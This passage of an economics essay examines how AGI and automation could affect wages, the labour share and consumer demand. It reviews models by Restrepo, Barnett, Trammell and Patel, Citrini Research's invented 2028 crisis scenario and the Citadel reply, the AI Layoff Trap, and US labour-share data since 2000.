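In supplementary work that people keep to themselves, the wage is lower than this. If it were higher, AI would take the work over.

Better software does not necessarily reduce pay. If every task needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and the translator would still earn $200. But if only translation needed half as much compute, the translator's pay would fall by about half.

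Labour's share of income falls towards zero because the supply of compute grows while the number of workers does not. Suppose 100 workers earn $200 a day each and 100,000 units of compute bring in 20 cents a day each, so that both groups earn $20,000. If compute grows a thousandfold at the same rate per unit, its owners earn $20 million a day, while the workers still earn $20,000, or 0.1 percent of the total.

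The owners of the world's computers could take a long time to earn as much as eight billion people. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform 10^21. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain uses, the world would need 80,000 to 8 million times as much compute to reach that point, or 16 to 23 years of doubling every year. The comparison is very rough, since AI may need far less compute than a brain for much paid work.

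Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers with the usual mix of skills moved to a zone without AGI and produced goods the old way. They would earn what they did before AGI. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, moving them would raise the economy's output, but in competitive markets any change that raised output would already have happened. Wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as before.

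This reassurance is limited because it compares wages with those in an economy that has no compute. Without AI, wages would rise every year, so wages that only match their old level still fall behind. Individual workers can also lose a great deal. People who do the last task in their field that AI cannot do may earn a large premium for being scarce, but once AI can do it, their pay drops immediately to the cost of the compute. If the constraint is compute rather than software, firms automate more gradually and total wages rise along the way.

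Wages could keep rising if AI also did scientific research. In Restrepo's extension of the model, more knowledge makes both people and compute more productive. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and knowledge by 10 percent, wages would rise by 10 percent a year and output by about 30 percent. The labour share would still shrink by nearly a fifth every year.

In *Discussion*, the published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from full automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, so the comparison with a world without compute does not show whether full automation would help them. They point to evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert tasks in a job. They also worry that the owners of AI would gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then not receive even what they add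 to output.

Their technical objection is to the assumption that doubling people and compute doubles output. This assumption fails if production also needs something neither can supply, such as rare earth minerals.

They also question whether compute will keep growing. The performance per dollar of general-purpose processors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips kept improving for longer, and better algorithms improved language models more than better hardware did between 2014 and 2023. Still, if compute stopped growing, the labour share in Restrepo's model would stop falling.

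### Scarce land and wages below subsistence

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a bleaker argument that turns on scarce inputs. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a formula that includes land (W):

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

AGI can fully replace people here, so L counts human and artificial workers together. The wage is a × Y ÷ L.

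In the short run, physical capital could be the scarce input, because companies can copy AI software onto new computers much faster than anyone can double a railway network. If a is 0.6 and ten times as many workers share the same equipment and land, the formula gives a 60 percent fall in wages. With a hundred times as many workers, wages fall by 84 percent.

In the long run, AGI can build more equipment but not more land. If workers and capital both grow by a factor of n, wages are multiplied by n^(−c), where c is land's share of income. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put natural resources at about 5 percent of world income. With c at 0.05, a thousandfold expansion lowers wages by 29 percent, and a millionfold expansion halves them. A 90 percent fall would require expansion by a factor of 10^20. The long-run argument for a large fall in wages therefore depends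 on land's share of income rising well above 5 percent, which could happen if machines competed with farms for space and energy.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor, because people who could not feed themselves died and the workforce shrank. Barnett argues that AGI would remove this floor. The number of artificial workers would keep growing as long as each one earned enough to cover its running costs, which could be less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

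Barnett also gives the main reply, that AGI would speed up innovation. To keep wages steady in the long-run case, technology (A) has to grow by a factor of n^c. If the artificial workforce and its equipment doubled every year, productivity would need to grow by only 3.5 percent a year. The short-run case is much harder to offset, since if the workforce grew tenfold with no new equipment, technology would have to become 2.5 times as productive.

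Barnett expects the effect of innovation to dominate for some years but not forever, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Growth of 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by 10^129 in 30,000 years, so growth must end at some point, though perhaps not for thousands of years.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. These odds do not come from the formula, and they also allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people.

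Comparative advantage is a common reply to this pessimism. It suggests that people could find work even if machines were better at everything, by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading. But Barnett points out that it sets no minimum for what the work pays, so someone could have a job and still be unable to buy food. Another reply, in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, is that people, unlike the horses that engines replaced, can use new technology and own machines. Owning machines would help, but the income from them would not be a wage.

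### Capital income and who receives it

If almost no income comes from wages, people's incomes depend on who owns the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would raise capital's share of income towards 100 percent and concentrate it among fewer and fewer people. The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars or taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth.

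Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75. But company shares are much more concentrated than houses, and shares would gain more from automation, so they suggest it would be around 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

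Inequality could then keep growing because some families save more than others. If capital earns 10 percent a year, a family that saves 90 percent of its income becomes about 6.5 times as rich after fifty years as one that starts with the same wealth and saves half. Today a family without wealth can catch up by working, but it could not do so under full automation.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. That would require either machines that substitute perfectly for people or capital that grows forever. Investors keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new machine has to earn 33 percent of its value a year, no matter how many already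 exist.

In the two-input economy from the start of this section, if σ is 2 and a machine costs one unit of output, a new machine initially earns 40 percent of its cost each year. The return falls as more machines are added, but never below 16 percent.

| Yearly return that investors need, percent | Machines per worker when investment levels off (start = 1) | Labour share, percent |
|---|---|---|
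| 33 | 2 | 52 |
| 20 | 36 | 20 |
| 13 | no limit | falls towards 0 |

The technology is the same in each row, so an elasticity above 1 does not by itself make the labour share vanish. This is a serious objection to Trammell and Patel, and also to Restrepo, who assumes that compute grows without asking whether that growth would be profitable.

Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless is less convincing. In Restrepo's model, people whom AI can replace perfectly still earn what the compute to do their work would cost. Their share of income disappears only if compute keeps growing.

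Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a global progressive tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they respond by investing less. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth but see almost no other way to limit inequality. Albrecht's objection is strong while most people live on wages, but it weakens as the labour share falls. If wages were only 5 percent of GDP, a tax that cut them by a fifth would cost workers 1 percent of GDP, which a modest transfer could make up for.

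### Services that people want from people

Even if machines could do all work, customers might still pay for a person to do some of it. *What will remain for people to do* lists such preferences among the limits to automation, along with tasks that call for human moral judgment. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes a "relational sector" in which the human is part of what the customer buys, such as therapy, teaching, hospitality and live performance. Imas expects people to spend much of the money they save there as AI makes other goods cheap, in which case the labour share could fall, but not to zero.

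Imas supports this with past changes in demand. When farming became more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on services. One study that Imas cites attributes over 75 percent of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more.

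Trammell, writing alone in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows that even a mild preference for people could keep the labour share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is what machines provide and L is what people provide. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But the value of one more machine-made good falls quickly as such goods pile up. If L stays at 1, labour receives 12 percent of spending when K is 2, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

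Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, because AI would keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers, but people later invented cars and smartphones. In the formula, new products raise the number 10, so machine-made goods keep their value as their quantity grows. Time also limits demand for human performers, since people at a human concert can't spend that hour on something that machines may do better.

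The evidence so far favours Trammell on the direction of the labour share. Richer households do spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, yet the US labour share has fallen as the country has grown richer. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of US GDP. Imas counts a much broader group, including education and care, that employs nearly 50 million Americans. But parents and patients rely on teachers and nurses partly because no machine can do the whole job, so employment in these jobs does not show how many people would pay extra for a human if a machine could do the same work.

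Even a small preference could greatly affect pay. If US GDP were ten times what it is now, employees would need only 5 percent of it to earn as much in total as they do today. But that money might go to a few famous performers, and Trammell warns that typical wages could become a tiny fraction of GDP even if the labour share did not.

### Living on something other than wages

If machines could do all work, output could be many times today's payroll while wages made up almost none of it. If US GDP grew by 8 percent a year for thirty years, reaching about $330 trillion in today's prices, and the labour share fell to 1 percent, employees would earn $3.3 trillion, against about $16.4 trillion now. Restoring their present income would take a transfer of 4 percent of GDP. If pay would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, raising their income to that level would take 8 percent.

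Instead of receiving such a transfer every year, households could own enough of the machines to live on the income from them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* compares both kinds of policy in a model with many individual households. With little intervention, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. Taxing wealth lowers it to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income leaves it almost unchanged. Households can therefore receive a basic income without coming to own much of the capital that funds it.

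Ownership matters even more for a country that imports its AI. In the same simulation, licence fees paid to foreign AI companies equal about an eighth of output, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70 percent of the country's capital. A tax on residents' wealth would not apply to those owners, so the government has to tax the AI companies' local sales or the fees as they leave the country.

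## Citrini's 2028 scenario: output that households cannot buy

If most income goes to the people who own the machines, firms may struggle to sell everything the machines make. The best-known version of this worry is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, also known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. It is written as an imagined report from June 2028, based on an idea by co-author Alap Shah. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and its later events and news headlines are invented.

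### The imagined crisis

The scenario begins in 2026, when companies discover that AI coding tools can copy much of the software they rent, so they demand discounts or build their own. Software firms lose revenue, lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI, and other employers of office workers do the same. In the essay's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI.

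AI agents that shop on people's behalf avoid card fees, estate agents' commissions and delivery apps' charges, which ruins businesses that relied on customers not comparing prices. Laid-off office workers take worse jobs and push down pay there too. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are next. As sales weaken, firms buy more AI to protect their profits and lay off more workers.

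By the second quarter of 2027, the United States is in recession. Software companies then default on loans, many of them held by life insurers, and share prices crash in November. By June 2028, investors doubt whether even borrowers with excellent credit can repay their share of the $13 trillion in US mortgages. Unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The labour share has dropped from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent, and federal revenue is 12 percent below official projections. Politicians are arguing over payments to displaced workers and a public claim on AI income.

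In Citrini Research's scenario, a 2 percent fall in office employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent, and office workers account for 75 percent of that spending. If 2 percent of them stopped all such spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent, unless the people laid off were unusually big spenders. The rest of the fall has to come from people who still have jobs but spend less because they fear losing them.

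Investors reacted to the essay on the next trading day, 23 February. The S&P 500 fell by 1.0 percent, American Express by 7.2 percent and Mastercard by 5.8 percent, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). The Edge Singapore reported that the delivery company DoorDash fell by more than 6.5 percent. But President Trump had also threatened higher tariffs, and tensions with Iran were rising. IBM fell by 13 percent after Anthropic announced that its coding tool could modernise old programs that run mainly on IBM computers. The falls suggest that investors took the threat to particular companies seriously, but they are little evidence of a coming slump.

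### "Ghost GDP" in the national accounts

Citrini Research uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Taken literally, no such output exists. All output is somebody's income, and households, firms, governments or foreigners buy all of it. If a firm cannot sell some of its goods, the accounts record them as the firm's own investment in inventories, but the firm will soon cut production. Firms cannot stockpile services such as legal advice.

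Machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, as the essay points out, but the income they generate goes to people and companies, who can spend, invest or save it. In the essay's example, the $30 million that employees lose becomes $15 million of extra profit for the company and $15 million of revenue for AI suppliers. Buying AI services does not itself replace the employees' spending, because it counts in the accounts as a cost of producing something else. The purchase helps only when the suppliers invest the money or pay it to people who spend it.

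The essay is also inconsistent about output. In its scenario, real GDP has been falling since early 2027, yet in 2028 "the output is still there". If firms were producing less because they expected to sell less, this would be a familiar kind of recession.

### Moving $1 trillion from wages to profits

Suppose AI moves $1 trillion a year, about 6 percent of US compensation, from wages to profits, and output is unchanged at first. Suppose also that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 40 cents. (Both rates are round numbers for illustration, and the example ignores taxes.) Workers then spend $900 billion less and owners spend $400 billion more, so consumption falls by $500 billion. For output to stay the same, investment, government purchases or net exports must rise by that amount.

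| Owners' spending from each extra dollar, cents | Fall in consumption, billions of dollars | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 500 | 1.5 |
| 70 | 200 | 0.6 |

Firms could fill the gap by building more data centres. In *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities' reply to the essay, Frank Flight puts AI investment at $650 billion a year. That investment would have to grow by about three-quarters to fill the gap. If half of the new equipment were imported, the increase would have to be $1 trillion, because imports do not create demand for American output.

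The government could instead borrow $556 billion from the owners and give it to workers, who would spend $500 billion of it. That would be enough to maintain output, but workers would still have $444 billion less than their old income. If investment filled the whole gap in spending, workers would be short the full $1 trillion, or 3 percent of GDP.

If nothing fills the gap, firms sell less and cut production, which reduces other people's incomes. If people spend 50 cents less for each dollar of income they lose, output eventually falls by $1 trillion. Central banks usually respond by cutting interest rates, which encourages borrowing and investment. Lower rates would limit the recession if they led somebody to spend more, even though, as Citrini Research objects, cheap credit would not make human work valuable again.

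The shift in the essay is much larger. A ten-point fall in the labour share is worth $3.3 trillion a year in today's economy, and at the same spending rates it would cut consumption by $1.65 trillion, or 5 percent of GDP. In the essay, the big cloud companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year, which is at most about $150 billion more than Flight's figure for 2026. A slump on these numbers is consistent with the accounts, but only because the essay leaves most of the lost consumption unreplaced. GDP would have to be 22 percent above its no-AI path for workers to earn as much from a 46 percent share as from a 56 percent share. Without that gain, fully compensating workers would take a transfer of 10 percent of GDP.

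### The reply from Citadel Securities and other objections

Flight first disputes the speed of the layoffs. Survey data showed that daily use of AI at work was stable, and job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier. These data are from early 2026, before most of the events in the essay, so they cannot rule out a later acceleration. Flight also argues that replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more computing power, which would become more expensive until people were cheaper for some tasks. This limit is real but, as in Restrepo's model, it gives little protection to a worker whose job AI can do cheaply.

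Flight then considers whether lost wages lead to lost demand. Demand cannot collapse while measured output rises, because someone must be buying the output. This rules out "Ghost GDP", but not the recession that follows it in the essay, when output falls too. Flight accepts that owners spend less of each dollar than workers do, but replies that owners still spend some of it and can also invest their profits or pay tax on them.

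Flight says a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. Those conditions seem too strict. In the example above, moving 6 percent of compensation lowered consumption by 1.5 percent of GDP. A shift of that size could cause a recession if investment and policy responded slowly, though it might not last.

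Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that ruined companies do not imply a ruined economy, because one business's lost revenue is another's saving. In Citrini's essay, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from between 2.5 and 3 percent to under 1 percent. On a $400,000 house, that leaves at least $6,000 with the buyer or seller, who can spend it on something else. The essay includes the agents' loss but omits this gain. Albrecht's objection is convincing for fees and commissions but weaker for wages, because a company that saves a wage may not spend the money soon.

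Other critics argue from history. In *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, Cingari (2026) reports Wall Street economists' view that productivity booms have fuelled growth rather than ended it. Flight adds that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that the working week would fall to fifteen hours, but people chose to consume more instead. These arguments challenge the essay's claim that displaced workers will find no comparable work. Citrini Research answers that history cannot settle the matter because AI can learn the new jobs too.

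The essay's claim about pay has some historical support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause" of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Workers can evidently miss out on growth for decades. But the British economy kept growing, so other buyers must have bought the output that workers could not afford. The episode is therefore a better precedent for a long fall in workers' share of income than for a collapse in demand.

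### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why firms would lay off workers even if they lost their own customers as a result.

Suppose seven companies compete in one market. Each job pays $100, and AI can do it for $30, so replacing a worker saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income in this market. Each replacement therefore removes sales worth

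$100 × 0.7 × 0.5 = $35

The seven companies share the market equally, so the one that replaced the worker loses only $5 of sales, and its rivals lose the other $30.

Installing the AI costs almost nothing for the easiest job and $100 for the hardest. Each company keeps automating until the next job would cost $65, which is the $70 it would save minus the $5 it would lose in its own sales. If the companies decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop much sooner.

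| | Companies decide together | Each decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated, percent | 35 | 65 |
| Change in profit per original job, dollars | +6.1 | +1.6 |
| Workers' income, percent of its starting level | 75.5 | 54.5 |

(The inputs are the paper's illustrative values, in dollars, and the results follow from its formulas.)

Both workers and owners do worse when each company decides alone. Even companies that know this would automate 65 percent of jobs, because that is each company's best choice whatever its rivals do. An agreement to automate less would fail because each company would gain by breaking it. More competition makes the problem worse because each company bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and so would stop at 35 percent.

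The losses can be worse. If AI cost $70 per job and installation were free, each company would save $30 and lose $5 of sales by replacing a worker. Every company would therefore automate everything, and each would lose $35 of sales per job to save $30, leaving it worse off than if nobody had automated.

A basic income leaves this incentive unchanged because everyone receives it, with or without a job. It raises the companies' sales, but by the same amount no matter how many jobs they automate. Automating one more job still saves a company $70 and loses it $5 in sales. A proportional tax on profits does not change the choice either. If the government takes a fifth of all profit, the company keeps four-fifths of whatever it earns, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it.

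Payments that go only to displaced workers reduce the problem, because they replace some of the spending that layoffs remove. Giving workers a stake in profits also helps, but in the model it cannot fully solve the problem unless workers spend all their income in the market.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose when the task is automated. In the example, the tax is $30 per job. It cuts the company's gain from the next replacement, before installation costs, from $65 to $35, so the company stops automating at 35 percent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as displaced workers recovered more of their pay. However, the government would have to measure automation inside each company, and companies might move the automated work abroad.

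The result depends above all on displaced workers remaining poorer. If they found new jobs at their old pay, companies deciding separately would automate exactly as much as they would if they decided together. If the new jobs paid better, companies deciding separately would automate too little.

It also depends on nobody else's spending rising enough to replace that of laid-off workers. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the market. If they spent half of their profits there, the incentive to automate would weaken only a little, and the seven companies would automate 61 percent of jobs instead of 65. A more serious omission is that the people who receive the money companies pay for AI and its installation never spend it. The model also has no investment boom and no central bank. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single market understates the harm,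 because laid-off workers buy less from other industries too. But looking at a single market also leaves out the new income that other industries receive.

In the basic model, companies keep producing the same amount, and prices drop until customers buy it all. Customers therefore gain part of what rivals lose, as in the one-firm example. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede this for AI that raises output per task. Their model explains well why companies would not restrain themselves, but it does not show that goods would go unsold.

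A basic income would not slow automation in the model, but it would still give people money to live on. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend combining it with the automation tax.

If the model is right, profits should shrink in competitive industries during mass layoffs. US corporate profits as a whole instead grew by 23 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way.

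### Whether spending still follows pay

American households have so far kept spending even though workers' share of income has fallen. Dean Baker measures this with the ratio of labour compensation to consumption. Wilkins reports in *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance* that the ratio was 75 to 76 percent from 2013 until the pandemic and had fallen below 72 percent by the second half of 2025. Consumption was therefore almost 5 percent higher than the earlier ratio would imply, a difference of about $1 trillion a year, or 3 percent of GDP.

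Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) puts consumption in the third quarter of 2026 at about $22.5 trillion. Compensation of about $16.4 trillion is 73 percent of that, which implies an excess of roughly $0.8 trillion over the old relation. The comparison is loose because Wilkins does not specify which measure of compensation Baker used.

Baker attributes the excess to the AI boom, particularly rising share prices. McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, likewise argues that rising asset prices have sustained consumption while hiring has slowed. Other factors could also lower the ratio, such as an ageing population, because retired people spend pensions and savings without receiving compensation.

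How much a fall in share prices would reduce consumption is disputed. In September 2026, Baker's *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* put the value of the US stock market at nearly $80 trillion. The 38 percent fall in Citrini's scenario would erase about $30 trillion of that. The effect on consumption depends on how much less people spend for each dollar of wealth they lose.

| Fall in spending per dollar of lost wealth | Fall in consumption, billions of dollars a year | Percent of GDP |
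|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 300 | 0.9 |
| 2 cents | 610 | 1.8 |
| 2.6 cents | 790 | 2.4 |
| 3 cents | 910 | 2.8 |

Baker uses 3 cents. Econbrowser cites research that found 2.6 cents in 2019, down from 3.4 in 2000, as wealth became more concentrated. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, puts the standard estimate at about 2 cents. The economist Jason Furman argues for only 1 cent since the pandemic, because consumption is not unusually high as a share of GDP despite the huge rise in share prices. Baker (2026), in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, replies that people may regard the high cost of buying a home as spending, even though it counts as saving in the accounts, but he admits that this is speculative. The dollar amounts in the table are probably somewhat high, because foreigners own some American shares.

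The evidence weakens the essay's claim that spending must soon follow wages down, but it also suggests that consumption could fall sharply if share prices did. Baker estimates that the end of the AI boom would reduce demand by 3 to 4 percent of GDP, about half of it from the collapse of AI investment. In Citrini's scenario AI succeeds and the investment continues, so only the loss of consumption would reduce demand.

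### Who receives the income from automation

Consumption can also fall when firms sell everything they produce. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which prices always adjust so that all output finds a buyer. Without a tax on automation, output has four uses:

output = household consumption + replacement of worn-out capital + cost of adopting automation + automation profits that go to owners outside the country's households

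If output rises by $100 billion but the last three uses take $120 billion more, households consume $20 billion less. This is a more coherent version of "Ghost GDP", because the output missing from household consumption goes to those three uses.

In Bayraktar's unfavourable scenario, automation replaces much low-skilled work, makes it harder for workers to move up to skilled jobs, wears out existing capital faster and benefits relatively few owners. Consumption and the capital stock both end up lower than without automation. In the favourable scenario, automation raises productivity more, destroys less capital and benefits more households, and consumption and the capital stock both end up higher than without automation.

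The unfavourable result relies on some extreme assumptions. About halfway up the model's scale of automation, capital loses roughly 18 percent of its value a year instead of 6 percent. That rate might be realistic for AI chips but not for buildings or most machinery. Bayraktar calls this scenario a stress test, and finds that consumption rises substantially if automation instead helps low-skilled workers move up. A rough comparison with US data on AI adoption, share ownership and spending rates places the US near the boundary between the two scenarios, so automation could either raise or lower American households' consumption.

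## The United States since 2000: output rose faster than pay

Since 2000, US output has grown while the share going to labour has shrunk. In early 2000, workers in nonfarm business received 63.9 percent of the value the sector produced, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*, which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). By the second quarter of 2026, their share had fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent. Output grew enough that an average hour of work still earns more in real terms than it did in 2000, but it earns considerably less than it would if the share had held and output were the same.

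### When the share fell

For most of the postwar period, the labor share stayed around 63 percent, according to *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post by New York Fed researchers on Liberty Street Economics. It began to fall in the early 2000s, dropped sharply during the financial crisis, levelled off in the 2010s and fell again after the pandemic.

Before 2000, the share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, that late rise did not happen. The New York Fed researchers think the path since 2020 looks more like the older pattern, which would mean the share could rebound. It has fallen further since they wrote in June 2026.

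The newest figures come from an index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), updated on 5 November. In that index, the third-quarter share was 0.7 percent lower than in the second quarter and 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier. The update also seems to have raised the second-quarter figure. If the share averaged about 56.6 percent in 2017, as the agency's August release implies, the index now gives roughly 53.4 percent for the second quarter and 53.0 percent for the third. The third-quarter share would then be the record low, slightly above the 52.8 percent in the headlines.

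Revisions of this size are common. In June, Scheid (2026) reported a first-quarter share of 54.1 percent, which the agency had lowered to 53.7 percent by August. The decline is still clear, because employees' share of gross domestic income also fell to a record low of 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

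### What workers gained and what they missed

Multiplying the change in real output by the change in the labour share shows whether growth made up for the smaller share. Between 2017 and the second quarter of 2026, output in nonfarm business rose by 27.1 percent and the labour share fell by 6.5 percent, according to the August release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

1.271 × 0.935 = 1.189

Workers as a group therefore earned 18.9 percent more. They also worked 5.9 percent more hours, so an hour earned 12.2 percent more.

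| Nonfarm business, 2017 to second quarter of 2026 | Change, percent |
|---|---|
| Output | +27.1 |
| Hours worked | +5.9 |
| Output per hour | +20.0 |
| Labour share | −6.5 |
| Total labour income, at output prices | +18.9 |
| All other income, at output prices | +37.7 |
| Labour income per hour, at output prices | +12.2 |
| Labour income per hour, at consumer prices | +9.2 |

"All other income" covers profits, interest, depreciation and taxes on production. It grew twice as fast as labour income.

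The last two rows differ because workers buy a different mix of goods and services from the mix that businesses sell. Businesses raised their prices by about 33 percent over the period, while consumer prices rose by about 36 percent. An hour's pay therefore bought 9.2 percent more, less than half the rise in output per hour.

The gain per worker was even smaller because the average worker worked fewer hours. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter of 2025 was almost 19 percent above its 2017 level, while output per worker was 15.7 percent above it. After accounting for the lower labour share, income per worker had risen by about 11 percent when adjusted for output prices and 7 percent when adjusted for consumer prices.

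A rougher calculation covers the whole period since 2000. Output per hour grew by 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and by 2.1 percent a year after that. Suppose it also grew by 2.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2007, which is the average since 1947. Output per hour is then about 61 percent higher than in early 2000, and

1.61 × (52.8 ÷ 63.9) = 1.33

Hourly pay, adjusted for output prices, is about a third higher than in 2000. This estimate relies on a guess about productivity growth before the end of 2007, but even if productivity had not grown in those years, hourly pay would be up by about 13 percent.

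Workers are paid more than in 2000 because growth more than made up for their smaller share of output. But they are paid far less than they would be if output had grown just as much and they had kept 63.9 percent of it. The 11.1-point drop in their share is worth about $2.7 trillion a year, or 8.4 percent of GDP.

Workers may have lost less than that, because whatever lowered their share may also have raised output. By the break-even formula from Tabarrok's calculation, they would have lost nothing if the same forces had made output 21 percent larger than it would otherwise have been (63.9 ÷ 52.8 = 1.21). That is a large increase, equal to about two-fifths of all productivity growth since 2000. Automation could plausibly account for some of it, but higher profit margins could not, since a firm that charges more for the same product adds nothing to output.

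These figures are also averages, which high earners pull up. As econjared points out, mid-wage workers have fallen well behind growth in the Economic Policy Institute's comparison of productivity with median pay. The same post quotes journalist Greg Ip's calculation that, after inflation, hourly wages had risen by 3 percent since the end of 2019 and profits by 50 percent. So the typical worker's gain since 2000 is probably smaller than a third.

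### The record low of mid-2026

A simple approximation in the econjared post separates the reasons for any particular drop:

change in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − inflation − productivity growth

For the second quarter of 2026, using the August release's annual rates and the prices that businesses charge, this gives

2.7 − 7.0 − 1.4 = −5.7 percent

At that rate, the share falls from 53.7 to 52.9 percent in one quarter, matching the agency's first estimate. The share fell because prices rose much faster than either hourly pay or productivity. Productivity contributed little to the fall, since hourly pay rose faster than productivity.

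Labour costs per unit of output rose at a rate of only 1.3 percent, while all other payments per unit rose at 14 percent. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, blames oil for the inflation of that spring and summer. The United States produces a lot of oil, so higher oil prices raise the profits of American companies even if no machine has replaced a worker. Part of the record low may therefore reverse when oil gets cheaper.

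In the year to that quarter, hourly pay fell by 0.1 percent after inflation, even though output per hour rose by 2.2 percent.

The third quarter was better for pay. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Together, these figures imply that hourly pay rose at a rate of about 2.9 percent before inflation. Over the full year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Real hourly pay rose by 0.9 percent in the same year, according to the Bureau's *Business Sector* (2026), a series that also includes farms. That is less than half the rise that productivity growth would have allowed.

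### How much of the decline is accounting

Some of the missing labour income may still be going to people who work for it. Changes in US tax law have encouraged business owners to replace ordinary corporations with partnerships and "S corporations", whose profits are reported on the owners' personal tax returns.

Suppose a surgeon owns a clinic that has $1 million left after paying its suppliers and other staff. As an ordinary corporation, the clinic pays the surgeon a salary of $900,000, which counts as compensation in the national accounts. As an S corporation, it pays a salary of $300,000 and passes on $700,000 as profit. The surgeon does the same operations for the same money, but $600,000 has moved from labour income to capital income.

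The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose work econjared summarises, conclude that this kind of relabelling explains about a third of the decline in the labour share. Most of the relabelled income is in professional services, finance and health care, where owners and workers are often the same people.

If the same fraction applied to the BLS measure, about 7.4 points of the 11.1-point decline since 2000 would be real, and the missing income would be $1.8 trillion a year instead of $2.7 trillion. This adjustment is rough because Zidar and Zwick's finding concerns corporations, while the BLS measure also covers unincorporated businesses.

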